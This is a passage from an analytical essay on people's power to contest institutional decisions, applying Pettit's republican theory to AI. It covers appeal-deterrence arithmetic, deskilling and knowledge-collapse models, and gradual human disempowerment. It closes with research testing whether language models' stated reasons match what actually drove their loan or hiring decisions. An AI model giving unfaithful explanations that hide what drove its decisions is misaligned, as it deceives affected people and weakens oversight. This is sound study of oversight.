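Inhibitory control works only if officials expect wrongful decisions to cause them enough trouble. In an invented example, a wrongful refusal saves an institution 200. Of the people it wrongly refuses, 2% challenge the decision and 70% of those win, and each loss costs the institution 5,000 in legal fees, compensation and staff time. The expected cost of a wrongful refusal is therefore 0.02 × 0.7 × 5,000 = 70. The institution still gains 130 on average, so the threat of a challenge does not deter it. If 6% challenge, the expected cost rises to 210 and wrongful refusals lose money. The break-even challenge rate is about 5.7%.

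| Victims who challenge | Challengers who win | Cost of each loss | Expected cost per wrongful refusal | More than the 200 saved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 5,000 | 70 | No |
| 6% | 70% | 5,000 | 210 | Yes |
| 2% | 100% | 5,000 | 100 | No |
| 100% | 70% | 200 | 140 | No |

The tribunal in the third row never makes a mistake, yet it fails to deter because so few people reach it. In the last row every victim appeals, but an institution that loses only has to pay the 200 it already owed, so it would be better off refusing everybody and paying those who win. An institution is therefore deterred only if losing costs it more than behaving properly would have.

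At the 2% rate, 20 of every 1,000 victims challenge and 14 win. Those 14 people have interventional control, and the people who run the appeals system can truthfully report that they uphold most of the complaints they hear. The other 986 victims get nothing, and the institution has no financial reason to treat the next 1,000 any better.

This assumes that the institution responds to cost and has a fair idea of the odds. Many officials obey the law because it is the law, and some fear a newspaper story more than an expense. Others don't bear the cost of their decisions, for instance when refusals save one department money and a different department pays for lost appeals. Penalties can help with honest mistakes only if the institution is able to find them.

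An institution that does respond to cost can also make challenges rarer. If it cut the rate from 6% to 2%, perhaps with a longer form and a shorter deadline, it would save 140 on each wrongful refusal. So the same incentive that makes some institutions behave better could lead others to obstruct complaints.

### What the public needs in order to challenge a firm

Pettit's theory is mainly about states, whose citizens can vote. Outsiders have no vote in a private firm, so editorial control is nearly all they could hope for. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, ask what it would take for the public to contest the decisions of firms that develop and deploy AI. They note that AI companies have invited public input, as when Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, but that the companies usually decide which questions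 are open and what to do with the answers. Cohen and Suzor give three conditions for something stronger than this kind of input.

People need to be able to organize, but most existing appeal routes deal with one person's complaint about one output and do little for a group that objects to a policy. In group lawsuits, courts may require proof of concrete injury and a separate assessment of each person's damages, which makes the cases unattractive to lawyers. In the illustration above, if the institution had wrongly refused 1,000 people for the same reason and one successful collective case obliged it to repay them all, it would lose the whole 200,000 it had saved, even if hardly anyone else complained.

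Power also has to be divided. Cohen and Suzor want many "semi-autonomous" people and bodies that can check one another, including auditors and safety staff inside the firm and large customers outside it. In one of their examples, a drug company's chief executive must personally approve any decision to overrule quality control. A division of power that is only formal may not last. In late 2023 the nonprofit board that oversaw OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. After staff threatened to resign and investors applied pressure, Altman returned and most of the board left. Cohen and Suzor observe that the board had the power to remove him but failed to give clear and persuasive reasons, so its decision looked arbitrary to outsiders. They also want the people who do this checking to be protected from dismissal, since companies have repeatedly dissolved or bypassed their own ethics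 boards.

Finally, the public needs information that the firm does not control. Cohen and Suzor suggest auditors who sell the firm no other services, public databases of incidents, and a version of freedom-of-information requests for companies. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, already review bad requests on a site called Turkopticon. Its organizers also campaign for better conditions, so collecting information has helped the workers organize.

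The conditions generally support one another. A campaign group cannot get far without evidence, and evidence has little effect unless somebody with power can act on it. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, illustrates this. According to Cohen and Suzor, it took complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, class actions, an ombudsman, several Senate inquiries and a royal commission to expose the scheme's errors and illegality. It is encouraging that people could achieve this together, but they had to do a discouraging amount of work. Cohen and Suzor draw their conditions from democratic theory and from cases like this one, so they do not establish how much of each condition is enough.

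### Who gets to be the editor?

People with education, money and spare time are better placed to challenge decisions. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that 10% of well-educated victims challenge wrongful refusals but only 1% of other victims do. The expected cost of wronging someone is then 350 in the first group and 35 in the second. An institution that could tell the groups apart would save money by treating the well-educated correctly and continuing to refuse everyone else. This might happen unintentionally, since an office that corrects decisions only when someone complains will mostly help the people who are able to complain.

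Pettit concedes that lobbies can dominate consultations. His answer is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised. It brings together a random sample of perhaps 300 people to study and discuss an issue before giving their views. A random sample does not favor people who volunteer. Inspectorates and proactive limits can also protect people who stay silent. These are good replies, but inspectorates need funding, often from the government they inspect, and campaign groups depend on supporters with money to give.

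Disadvantaged people can organize well and still lose. White (2014), in *What Kind of Democracy Should We Want?*, describes how disabled activists campaigned against a British welfare bill in 2012. The House of Lords, whose job was to revise bills, passed several significant amendments, arguably in part because of the campaign. The government then forced the bill through despite the amendments, claiming that a doctrine called "financial privilege" entitled the House of Commons to ignore the Lords on the matter.

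Giving the reviewing body real power invites the objection that unelected people will overrule elected ones. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) opposes letting courts refuse to apply laws that a legislature has passed. He sees no reason to think judges protect rights better than legislatures do. In the 1960s, after serious debate, the British Parliament liberalized abortion law, legalized homosexual acts between consenting adults and abolished the death penalty for murder. American courts, by contrast, struck down about 170 labor laws between 1880 and 1935. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, so Waldron thinks giving them the final say disenfranchises ordinary citizens for no good reason.

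Waldron assumes that democratic institutions work well and that most citizens take rights seriously. He also excludes court review of officials' decisions from his argument. A claimant who sues because an agency misapplied the law is asking the judge to enforce what the legislature decided, so the argument does not apply to most ordinary appeals. The distinction is less clear when a statute is so old or vague that the judge has to supply much of its meaning, and Waldron accepts that he would need to say more about this.

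Bellamy, in *Political Constitutionalism*, goes further and argues that judicial review is itself a form of arbitrary rule, because judges are not accountable to the people. This charge is awkward for Pettit, whose theory is about avoiding arbitrary power. Bellamy thinks competitive elections and majority rule are enough to protect rights. In a passage quoted in the Theopolis Institute's essay *Political Constitutionalism* (2017), he calls the tyranny of the majority "largely mythical" and warns that judicial review can entrench the privileges of dominant minorities.

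Pettit replies that officials can be under popular control without being elected. Whoever hears a challenge has to be independent of whoever made the decision, and judges who had to win elections would have a motive to please voters instead of applying the law. This argument is persuasive for individual cases, especially when the claimant is unpopular. In *Democracy*, Pettit (2024) adds that citizens can amend the constitution, which gives them indirect control over the checks it creates. This second argument is less convincing, because he also thinks constitutional change should ideally require a supermajority. Most citizens could then disagree with their judges for decades without being able to do anything about it.

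Pettit considers it an empirical question whether a country should have American-style judicial review, a European constitutional court or something else. Hickey (2018) uses Pettit's theory to defend judicial review in *The Republican Core of the Case for Judicial Review*. In *A rejoinder to Richard Bellamy*, he says that Bellamy overlooks the difference between short-term and long-term politics. Courts might, for instance, delay a majority for a few years without having the last word. Whether they only delay it in practice depends on how easily legislatures can respond, so Waldron's and Bellamy's objections seem most useful as reasons to limit judges' power over legislation. They are much weaker as reasons to stop judges from correcting officials.

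John McCormick thinks Pettit trusts people from the wrong class to do the editing. According to White, McCormick argues in his 2011 book *Machiavellian Democracy* that Pettit worries so much about majorities that he ends up with an aristocratic republic. McCormick prefers the Roman tribunate, an office that represented the common people. In the openDemocracy interview *Can democrats learn from Machiavelli*, he says Machiavelli valued the tribunate because it let the common people "beat back the insolence of the nobles".

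McCormick proposes a modern version for the United States, with 51 citizens chosen by lottery each year. The richest 10% could not serve, nor could anyone with a significant record of political office. The members would set their own agenda and call their own experts. Each year they could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision, and put at least one proposal to a referendum. They could also begin impeachment proceedings.

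Pettit has some sympathy for McCormick's proposal of a citizen assembly that excludes the rich and can veto three decisions a year. He praises the Romans for letting citizens appeal to tribunes against abuse, and he includes citizen assemblies among the bodies that can protest on people's behalf. But none of the devices he lists excludes the rich, and he does not say that an assembly should have a veto. White thinks Pettit is right about the danger from majorities and McCormick about the danger from a wealthy minority, which seems fair. Three vetoes a year would not help a claimant whose file an agency had misread. But they could remove a law that had caused thousands of refusals, all of which a tribunal that can only apply the law would have to uphold.

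## How AI weakens people's power to challenge institutions

Every form of editorial control depends on someone inside the institution who can hear a claimant's objection, understand it and act on it, and who has some reason to do so. AI could remove any of these conditions even if all rights of appeal remain in place. Some of these effects are already visible in ordinary institutions, while others are predictions about much more capable AI.

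### Officials who can refuse

A caseworker who thinks a rule is producing an absurd result can ask a supervisor for an exception, hold back the refusal letter for a week, or phone the claimant about a missing document. This is the easiest kind of challenge for the claimant, because she only has to persuade one person who already has her file open. None of it counts as an appeal, and most of it leaves no record. If an AI system decides instead, she has to use the formal process for problems that a phone call used to solve.

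Officials' ability to refuse orders also restrains their superiors. A minister who wants to cut off an unpopular group needs many people to carry out the order, and some of them may object, resign or talk to a journalist. A minister who expects this may never give the order, which is inhibitory control in Pettit's sense. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) adds that a court can subpoena a human official, a committee can question her, and she has a reputation to lose, which a model's weights do not.

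Human staff do not always act decently, but they can later reveal an institution's aims. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* describes a Florida police program in which an algorithm identified residents as likely to commit crimes. Officers then visited them and charged them with offenses such as having overgrown grass. A former officer told the *Tampa Bay Times* that the aim was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue", and a lawsuit ended the program in 2024. If software had issued the fines, the newspaper would have had no former officers to interview.

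Discretion also lets a hostile official bend a rule against someone, so restoring it everywhere would be a mistake. The Stimson Center proposes that US federal law require an identifiable person to review life-altering AI decisions and record the reasons for approving or rejecting them. This would help if the reviewer had enough time to consider rejecting a decision. An official who signs 400 decisions in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each and provides little check on the AI system.

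### Institutions that need people less

People can put pressure on institutions that need their money, work or obedience. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits to have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. The same reasoning applies to firms. If couriers make all of a company's deliveries, a strike by all of them stops the business. Once machines make 90% of the deliveries, the same strike stops only one in ten, so the couriers have lost most of their power to disrupt the company even though the law on strikes hasn't changed.

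Employers may replace people sooner than the technology alone would justify. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a firm has to follow minimum-wage and safety rules and pay social contributions when it employs people, but has few equivalent costs when it uses AI. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes replacing people more attractive. Taxing AI work more like human work would presumably reduce the cost advantage of AI, but it would do little about the lost investment in skills.

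The closest precedent is the rentier state funded by oil. Oil replaces tax revenue, but an oil state still needs clerks, engineers and soldiers. AI could replace many of them too, so the danger may be greater. But the comparison may also be too pessimistic, because a government that owns an oil field can spend the income more or less as it likes, whereas AI profits would go to companies first. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect institutions to depend more on the companies that provide AI models as they depend less on citizens. This offers little reassurance, but a government in this position would still have to bargain with those companies, many of which need customers who have money.

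Cause and effect are also hard to separate in oil states. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it found oil, so oil cannot explain how the monarchy began, although it may help explain why the monarchy has lasted. Norway's democracy is also older than its oil. The comparison therefore supports the fairly modest conclusion that governments have *less* reason to yield when they need people less. Legal rights and elections can give governments other reasons to yield, particularly if people secure them while they still have leverage.

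### Too many decisions to examine

An AI system can handle millions of cases, far more than the hundreds a caseworker handles. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that appeals, audits and court review were all designed for human speed, so nobody can properly examine each automated decision. This is true, but appeals only require someone to examine the decisions that people contest. Suppose an agency's AI system makes a million decisions a year, and the agency has 50 reviewers who each get through eight cases a day for 220 days. They can review 88,000 cases, more than four times the 20,000 appeals they would receive if 2% of people appealed.

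If 20% appeal, there are 200,000 appeals and the backlog grows by 112,000 a year. AI makes this more likely by making appeals easier to write. Agencies have struggled with floods of paperwork even without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local election offices so many records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff away from running elections. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that overwhelmed agencies will respond with more complicated forms, fees for faster handling, or rules that let them ignore whole classes of submissions. These measures would most hurt people with little time or money. More challenges deter an institution only if it has to answer them, so a flood could weaken both interventional and inhibitory control.

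Agencies could use AI to sort the appeals, but sorting errors would affect who gets a hearing, and someone would have to check for them. Grouping similar cases seems more promising. If 100,000 people object to the same rule, one ruling could settle most of their appeals.

A reviewer with plenty of time may still be unable to learn why an AI system made a decision. The reasons the system writes out may not match the computation that produced the decision, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to cross-examine a model. Trade secrets can make the reasons even harder to find out. Some US courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. According to the Stimson Center, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a due-process challenge to COMPAS while acknowledging that the program was opaque.

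Human bureaucracies are opaque too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that a caseworker may act on intuition and never write down her reasons, and people can also be sincerely wrong about why they decided something. In some ways AI systems are easier to examine. An agency can log everything the system received, then run the same file a thousand times with only the claimant's age changed, which is impossible with a judge because the judge would remember the file.

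Researchers from the Max Planck Institute and the Technical University of Berlin showed that COMPAS favors jail over bail for defendants awaiting trial, because it puts preventing new offenses ahead of avoiding unnecessary detention. A judge could have the same preference for a whole career without anyone being able to demonstrate it. Outsiders often cannot get access to test AI, and no one has to act on what the tests find. These complaints therefore seem stronger than the complaint that AI is a black box.

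### The loss of expertise

To challenge a bad decision, someone has to know enough to recognize it, whether a reviewer inside the institution or an expert the claimant brings to a tribunal. If neither is available, even a well-run appeal will tend to confirm whatever the AI system decided, and interventional control is lost. The institution also loses its reversal capacity, because it has no competent people to take the work back.

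*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose an ability they had, from "never-skilling", in which they never develop the ability because AI does the work they would have learned from. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which people pick up mistaken habits from an AI system's errors.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after Polish clinics introduced AI to help find adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer), experienced doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this as a signal and not an established effect, because the study compared two periods without random assignment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that only 19 doctors took part, that the patients in the two periods differed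 in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no deskilling in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a real loss of skill. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to rely on it.

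Experiments with non-professionals point more clearly toward a loss. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, some participants had an AI assistant for 11 fraction problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 71% of the next three problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked without AI throughout. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had mainly asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so part of the gap between these two groups may come from differences between the people in them.

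Fifteen minutes of fraction problems is weak evidence about how AI affects skills over a career, but other studies have similar findings. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, which looks like never-skilling. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), an OECD synthesis found several studies in which people did better with AI, but once they lost it they had no advantage and sometimes did worse. None of these experiments tested caseworkers, judges or auditors, whose skills matter most for appeals.

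The loss may be preventable. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that assistants that hold back answers, for example by asking questions instead, can prevent it. Earlier studies had not shown that such assistants leave people better off than working without AI. An agency could get a similar effect by having staff decide a sample of cases before they see the system's answer, but this would use some of the time that agencies usually buy these systems to save.

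### A model of knowledge collapse

People could collectively lose expertise even if each of them used AI sensibly. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this could happen. In the model, a good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowing the symptoms does not help a doctor who does not understand the disease. People who work on a problem learn about both, but they benefit mainly from solving their own case, and the general knowledge they add mostly benefits others.

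An AI system that gives accurate advice on the particular case removes much of the reason to make the effort. Each user is better off taking the advice. But the effort was also what kept general knowledge up to date, and the world keeps changing. In the model, uncertainty about general matters evolves like this:

next period's uncertainty = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ this period's uncertainty + new learning) + change in the world

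Suppose uncertainty starts at 1, people add 1 unit of learning each period, and change in the world adds 0.5 to uncertainty. Next period's uncertainty is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) + 0.5 = 1, so knowledge holds steady. If AI advice halves the learning, uncertainty rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) + 0.5, or about 1.17. If learning stayed at that level, uncertainty would eventually settle at about 1.28, so knowledge would be poorer but would not collapse. It collapses only if people keep reducing their effort as general knowledge gets poorer and effort becomes less rewarding.

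Whether they do depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. Below 4, general knowledge settles at some positive level, though more accurate AI lowers that level. Above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and once AI advice passes a certain accuracy, every society in the model does, however much it knew at the start.

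An elasticity above 4 is a very strong response. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate the elasticity for any profession. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that effort is less elastic where institutions require a minimum of learning, as medicine does through years of compulsory training. They also cite evidence that activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, because people ask AI instead. That decline fits the model's account of shared knowledge, but it doesn't show that programmers know less.

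In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help. A regulator could also cap the accuracy of AI advice, if necessary after a period with no AI advice, so that people rebuild their knowledge. This would be hard to defend in practice, because a regulator who deliberately made medical advice worse would be harming today's patients to benefit future ones.

The main version of the model assumes that AI adds no general knowledge. In an extension where it does, knowledge falls to a low level but not to zero. That extension fits mathematics, where computers can check proofs, better than housing policy, where they can't check whether a rule is fair. The model also covers only the quality of decisions, not people's power to challenge them. That power depends partly on whether people themselves hold the knowledge, because a claimant's expert has to understand an error before she can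 explain it to a tribunal.

### Weakness that spreads

People who lose a challenge in one institution can often try another, as when a worker who loses at a tribunal turns to a union, a newspaper or a member of parliament. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this is how societies have usually corrected concentrations of power. When the rich captured political institutions, for example, people could still threaten unrest. The researchers think AI is different because it could reduce people's leverage in economic, political, military and cultural life at the same time.

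Several of the alternatives also depend on wages. Unions need dues from workers' pay, and newspapers need readers who can afford them. If wages fell sharply, people could lose several ways of challenging an employer at once. They could also lose virtual control, which is the control they have because they are able to step in. If many institutions used identical AI models, they could also all make the same error.

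*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes "firewalls" between systems, such as capital controls and limits on corporate political speech. These could slow the spread of problems, but some might also block remedies. For instance, taxing AI companies to support people without work requires moving money from the economy to the state. Barriers aimed at particular channels, such as corporate lobbying, seem safer than a general separation.

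### A simulation of irreversible decline

Sahoo combines several of these mechanisms in a simulation set after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. The process begins when AI systems promote whatever news provokes the strongest reaction, which leads institutions to put their money and staff into visible crises and neglect prevention. Human deliberation starts to look slow, institutions delegate more to AI, and people lose the ability to challenge its recommendations.

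The simulation has three main variables. *C* is human capacity to contest and modify AI recommendations, *D* is the share of decisions about resources that institutions make without human deliberation, and *S* is how strongly AI amplifies attention to crises. *D* rises as *S* rises and as *C* falls. Each year, capacity changes as follows:

next year's *C* = this year's *C* × (1 − 0.08 × *D* − 0.09 if people are not using their capacity)

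Full delegation therefore destroys 8% of capacity a year, and disuse destroys another 9%. Sahoo treats the loss as irreversible below some threshold, because rebuilding would cost more than institutions would be willing to pay. Without countermeasures, capacity reaches the threshold in 15 to 20 years. With ways to contest decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact issues, it takes 25 to 35 years, although a chart in the same paper shows about 25, plus or minus four. Sahoo concludes that such measures delay the loss but do not prevent it.

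This conclusion is largely built into the equation. The number that multiplies *C* can't exceed one, so capacity can shrink or stay level but never grow. No term represents training, hiring or a reform after a scandal. Any measure that slows the loss without stopping it therefore only delays reaching the threshold. The table shows how long capacity takes to fall under three assumptions, starting from 100% with full delegation and complete disuse.

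| Assumption | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity falls by 17% a year, as in Sahoo's equation | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Countermeasures halve the loss to 8.5% a year | 8 | 26 | 34 |
| Capacity falls by 17% a year, but training restores 5% of the original level annually | 7 | Never | Never |

With the training, capacity settles at about 29% of its original level. Sahoo gives no number for the threshold below which the loss counts as irreversible. Sahoo reports that capacity would recover under a full redesign of institutions, with protected budgets and compulsory human deliberation. The published equation cannot produce a recovery, so this result must rest on another assumption.

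The decay rates are also weakly supported. Sahoo takes them from research on outsourcing, privatization and forgetting, and one of the works cited for decay through disuse is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. With other rates, the time until irreversibility ranges from 8 to 50 years, and Sahoo presents the unchanged outcome as a sign of robustness. But the model has no recovery term, so continued losses at any positive rate lead to the same outcome.

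As a historical check, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The percentages must be shares of something much smaller, because they imply a total of less than $180 billion and the federal budget is in the trillions. In any case, a fall in prevention spending does not show that officials became less able to question an AI system.

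Two of Sahoo's arguments do not depend on the simulation and are more persuasive. The first is that ways of contesting decisions need auditors and experts to run them, so they may work worst when people need them most. The second is that they can make an institution look more accountable than it is. An institution that publishes a register of complaints may seem accountable enough to delegate even more decisions to AI, even if hardly any of the complaints succeed. Both arguments are good reasons to count how many decisions a complaints process changes.

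### The opposition that the scenarios leave out

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects on sociological grounds to scenarios in which society moves gradually toward disaster. It argues that these scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and include only feedback that makes matters worse. They also leave out serious opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how they were used. The paper uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through.

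According to the critique, several processes could alter the course of events. People who feel that AI is taking away their freedom may push back, and movements for and against AI may organize. Countries may adopt AI at different speeds, so some can learn from others' mistakes. Much also depends on how people interpret what is happening, just as a rumor can cause a run on a sound bank. Sudden social upheaval could therefore occur well before AI reaches the abilities people fear.

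This is a real gap in the gradual scenarios, and Sahoo's equation is an extreme case of it. The Florida lawsuit and the long campaign against Australia's robodebt scheme are examples of the corrective feedback that the scenarios leave out. But the critique does not estimate how strong such feedback would be, and it lists lock-in among its processes, which would make bad arrangements harder to undo. Opponents would also need some of the things that AI may erode, such as the ability to strike and experts who can explain what went wrong. They would probably be more effective early, while institutions still depend on them.

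## System design: notice, reasons, records and reversal

Even a good appeals officer can do little if nobody can establish what the AI system did. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan because its AI system scored her application 585 and the threshold is 600. Her chances of challenging the refusal depend partly on what engineers and managers decided, long before she applied, about what the system would disclose, what it would store and what the lender could undo.

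### From notice to repair

The loan applicant first has to know that there is something to challenge. If the letter says only that the lender has declined her application, she may not realize that software scored it, and so may not ask what data the software used. She also has to know how to object. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) takes Australian administrative law as a model. Government agencies there tell people about a decision and how to start a review, and best practice is to warn them of a likely refusal and let them respond before the agency decides. Poor instructions deter people from appealing. In a survey of 519 social media users that the paper cites, 245 had chosen not to appeal when a platform removed their content, some because they did not know how or expected no reply.

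The letter should also give reasons specific to her case. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented in October 2026 on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions, gives the example of a rejected job applicant. Telling the applicant that the employer considered "employment information" is almost useless. If the employer says that it recorded four months of relevant experience and requires twelve, the applicant can dispute the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it. Thornhill also separates the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. The borrower's income may help explain why she scored 585, but it does not explain why the lender set the threshold at 600, or why nobody made an exception for someone so close to it.

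Next she needs to see the data, including data that she did not supply. Lenders combine what applicants tell them with their own files and public records. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) points out that some of those records may belong to another person with the same name. Parking enforcement in Amsterdam shows how useful seeing the data can be. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how cars with cameras scan license plates and a person checks four photos for exceptional circumstances, such as unloading, before the city issues a fine. The motorist can then see photos on a website and has six weeks to appeal. If a photo shows that the car was waiting at a traffic light, the motorist can point to it without anyone needing to understand the software that read the plate.

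To find out whether a wrong entry affected the result, someone has to run the decision again. The lender therefore needs a record of the exact inputs, the version of the model, its instructions and settings, and the threshold at the time. If it kept only the score and has since updated the model, a rerun would test a different system.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same language model can give different outputs for identical inputs. An institution can reduce this variation by making the model always choose the most probable next word. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) used this setting with small open models and repeated 1,264 choices without changing anything, and the models made the same choice every time. A lender that rents its model from another company may have less control over the version and settings, but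 it could still run the application ten times. If the model approved it four times, chance played a large part in the refusal, which is a good reason for a person to review it.

The record should cover people as well as software. Thornhill proposes that institutions record what a human decision maker considered at the time of the decision. If the log shows that a loan officer confirmed the refusal without opening the applicant's payslips, the lender will find it hard to claim that a person reviewed her case.

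While she disputes the refusal, she could lose the house she wanted to buy. Thornhill therefore asks for protection against avoidable harm during a review. An agency that wants to stop a benefit can keep paying it until the review ends. A lender can't suspend a refusal without lending the money, but it can hold its interest rate open and avoid reporting the refusal to anyone else. Engineers have to build in such delays beforehand, because an automated system may pass a result to other systems within seconds.

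Finally, suppose she proves that her recorded income was out of date, and the lender discovers that a payroll feed stopped updating in March. Correcting her record fixes only her case, but with good logs the lender could find all 4,000 applications that used the feed after March and rerun them with current incomes. If 150 refusals became approvals, it could contact those people. Without the logs, those people would have to discover the fault themselves, and at the 2% challenge rate in the earlier illustration, only about three would object. Lyons and colleagues warn that reviews of individual decisions may not reveal faults of this kind, so institutions need audits too. A successful challenge should also lead the institution to reconsider its rules, as *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues.

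### Two uses of an explanation

The lender might explain the score of 585 by saying what would have raised it to 600. Researchers call this a "counterfactual explanation", and it has become the standard way of explaining a machine's decision to the person affected. It is popular partly because it is easy to produce and understand, and does not require anyone to look inside the model. It is mainly useful for "recourse", which means changing your circumstances to get a better decision next time. Recourse in this narrow sense assumes that the original decision was correct (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021, *Conceptualising Contestability*), whereas someone who challenges a decision thinks it was wrong.

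Suppose the system adds 5 points for every 1,000 of annual income and deducts 20 points for a gap in employment. The lender recorded the applicant's income as 31,000, but she earns 36,000. She also took a year of parental leave, which the system counted as a gap.

| What the applicant learns | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| Two more years at her present address would have added 15 points | Wait two years and apply again |
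| An income 3,000 higher would have added 15 points | Look for a better-paid job, unless she suspects that the record is wrong |
| The lender recorded her income as 31,000 | Prove that she earns 36,000, which raises her score to 610 |
| The system deducted 20 points for her parental leave | Argue that the rule is unlawful; without the deduction she scores 605 |

All four statements are true, and the lender could choose to tell her only the first. Huang and Grote (2026) discuss a similar case in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file for her. A counterfactual would help her only if it happened to mention that ratio, and since clerical errors are more or less random, nobody can ensure in advance that it will. Asking applicants to check their records is simpler and more reliable.

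Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are more useful for detecting discrimination. If a job applicant would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has a reason to demand a review. But applicants can't change their race, so a lender or employer that looks for explanations offering practical advice will leave this one out. Testing for discrimination can also take many counterfactuals. A model might reject an applicant who is neither white nor male, and still do so if either race or sex were changed alone, but accept the applicant if both were changed. Three characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. An institution that wants to avoid challenges can pick whichever explanation is least useful to the applicant.

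Huang and Grote therefore propose letting applicants put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker. They discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after he did badly on personality tests. Behm had bipolar disorder and may not have realized that it was relevant to the tests. A case worker who knew it was relevant could have suggested asking the model whether a better test result would have got him an interview. This seems a sensible way to use a few questions, but institutions would have to pay for expert help for people who are challenging them.

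Freiesleben and colleagues are more pessimistic about standard explanations. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a *larger* loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This looks absurd and may well reveal a fault in the model. They prove, however, that even if the applicant is right that a larger loan should not help, the conflict establishes only that the model makes a mistake somewhere among cases similar to hers, and its decision about her could still be correct.

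They identify three kinds of evidence that give the decision maker better reason to change its mind, by its own standards:

- Some of the data about the person are wrong, and correct data would change the result.
- Other models that are just as good would have decided differently.
- The person has relevant evidence that the system never considered. For example, a student whom a school accuses of cheating might produce early drafts of the essay.

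Suppose a lender refuses an applicant, but 40 of the 100 equally good models it could have trained would have approved her loan. The models differ only in choices such as the random numbers used in training. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models must be wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this as a minimum probability of error, but that probability applies to the lender's way of choosing a model. If refusal is correct, all 60 models that refuse her are correct, including the one the lender used. The split justifies a second look because it shows that the outcome depended on luck, but it does not show that she should get the loan.

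The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Huang and Grote ask what should be enough to start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should be enough to overturn a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside objections to the institution's own standards, such as the complaint that penalizing parental leave is unlawful. An applicant can reasonably get a review because of a strange counterfactual, but she will usually need something else to get the decision overturned.

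### Do a language model's stated reasons match its decision?

A language model can write a fluent explanation of why it refused a loan, but researchers call the explanation "faithful" only if it reflects what drove the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by changing one detail, checking whether the decision changes, and then checking whether the explanation mentions that detail.

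Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test for loans, hiring and university admissions. They gave seven models pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's apparent gender or how formally the applicant wrote. They then looked for details that shifted a model's decisions but that the model cited in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

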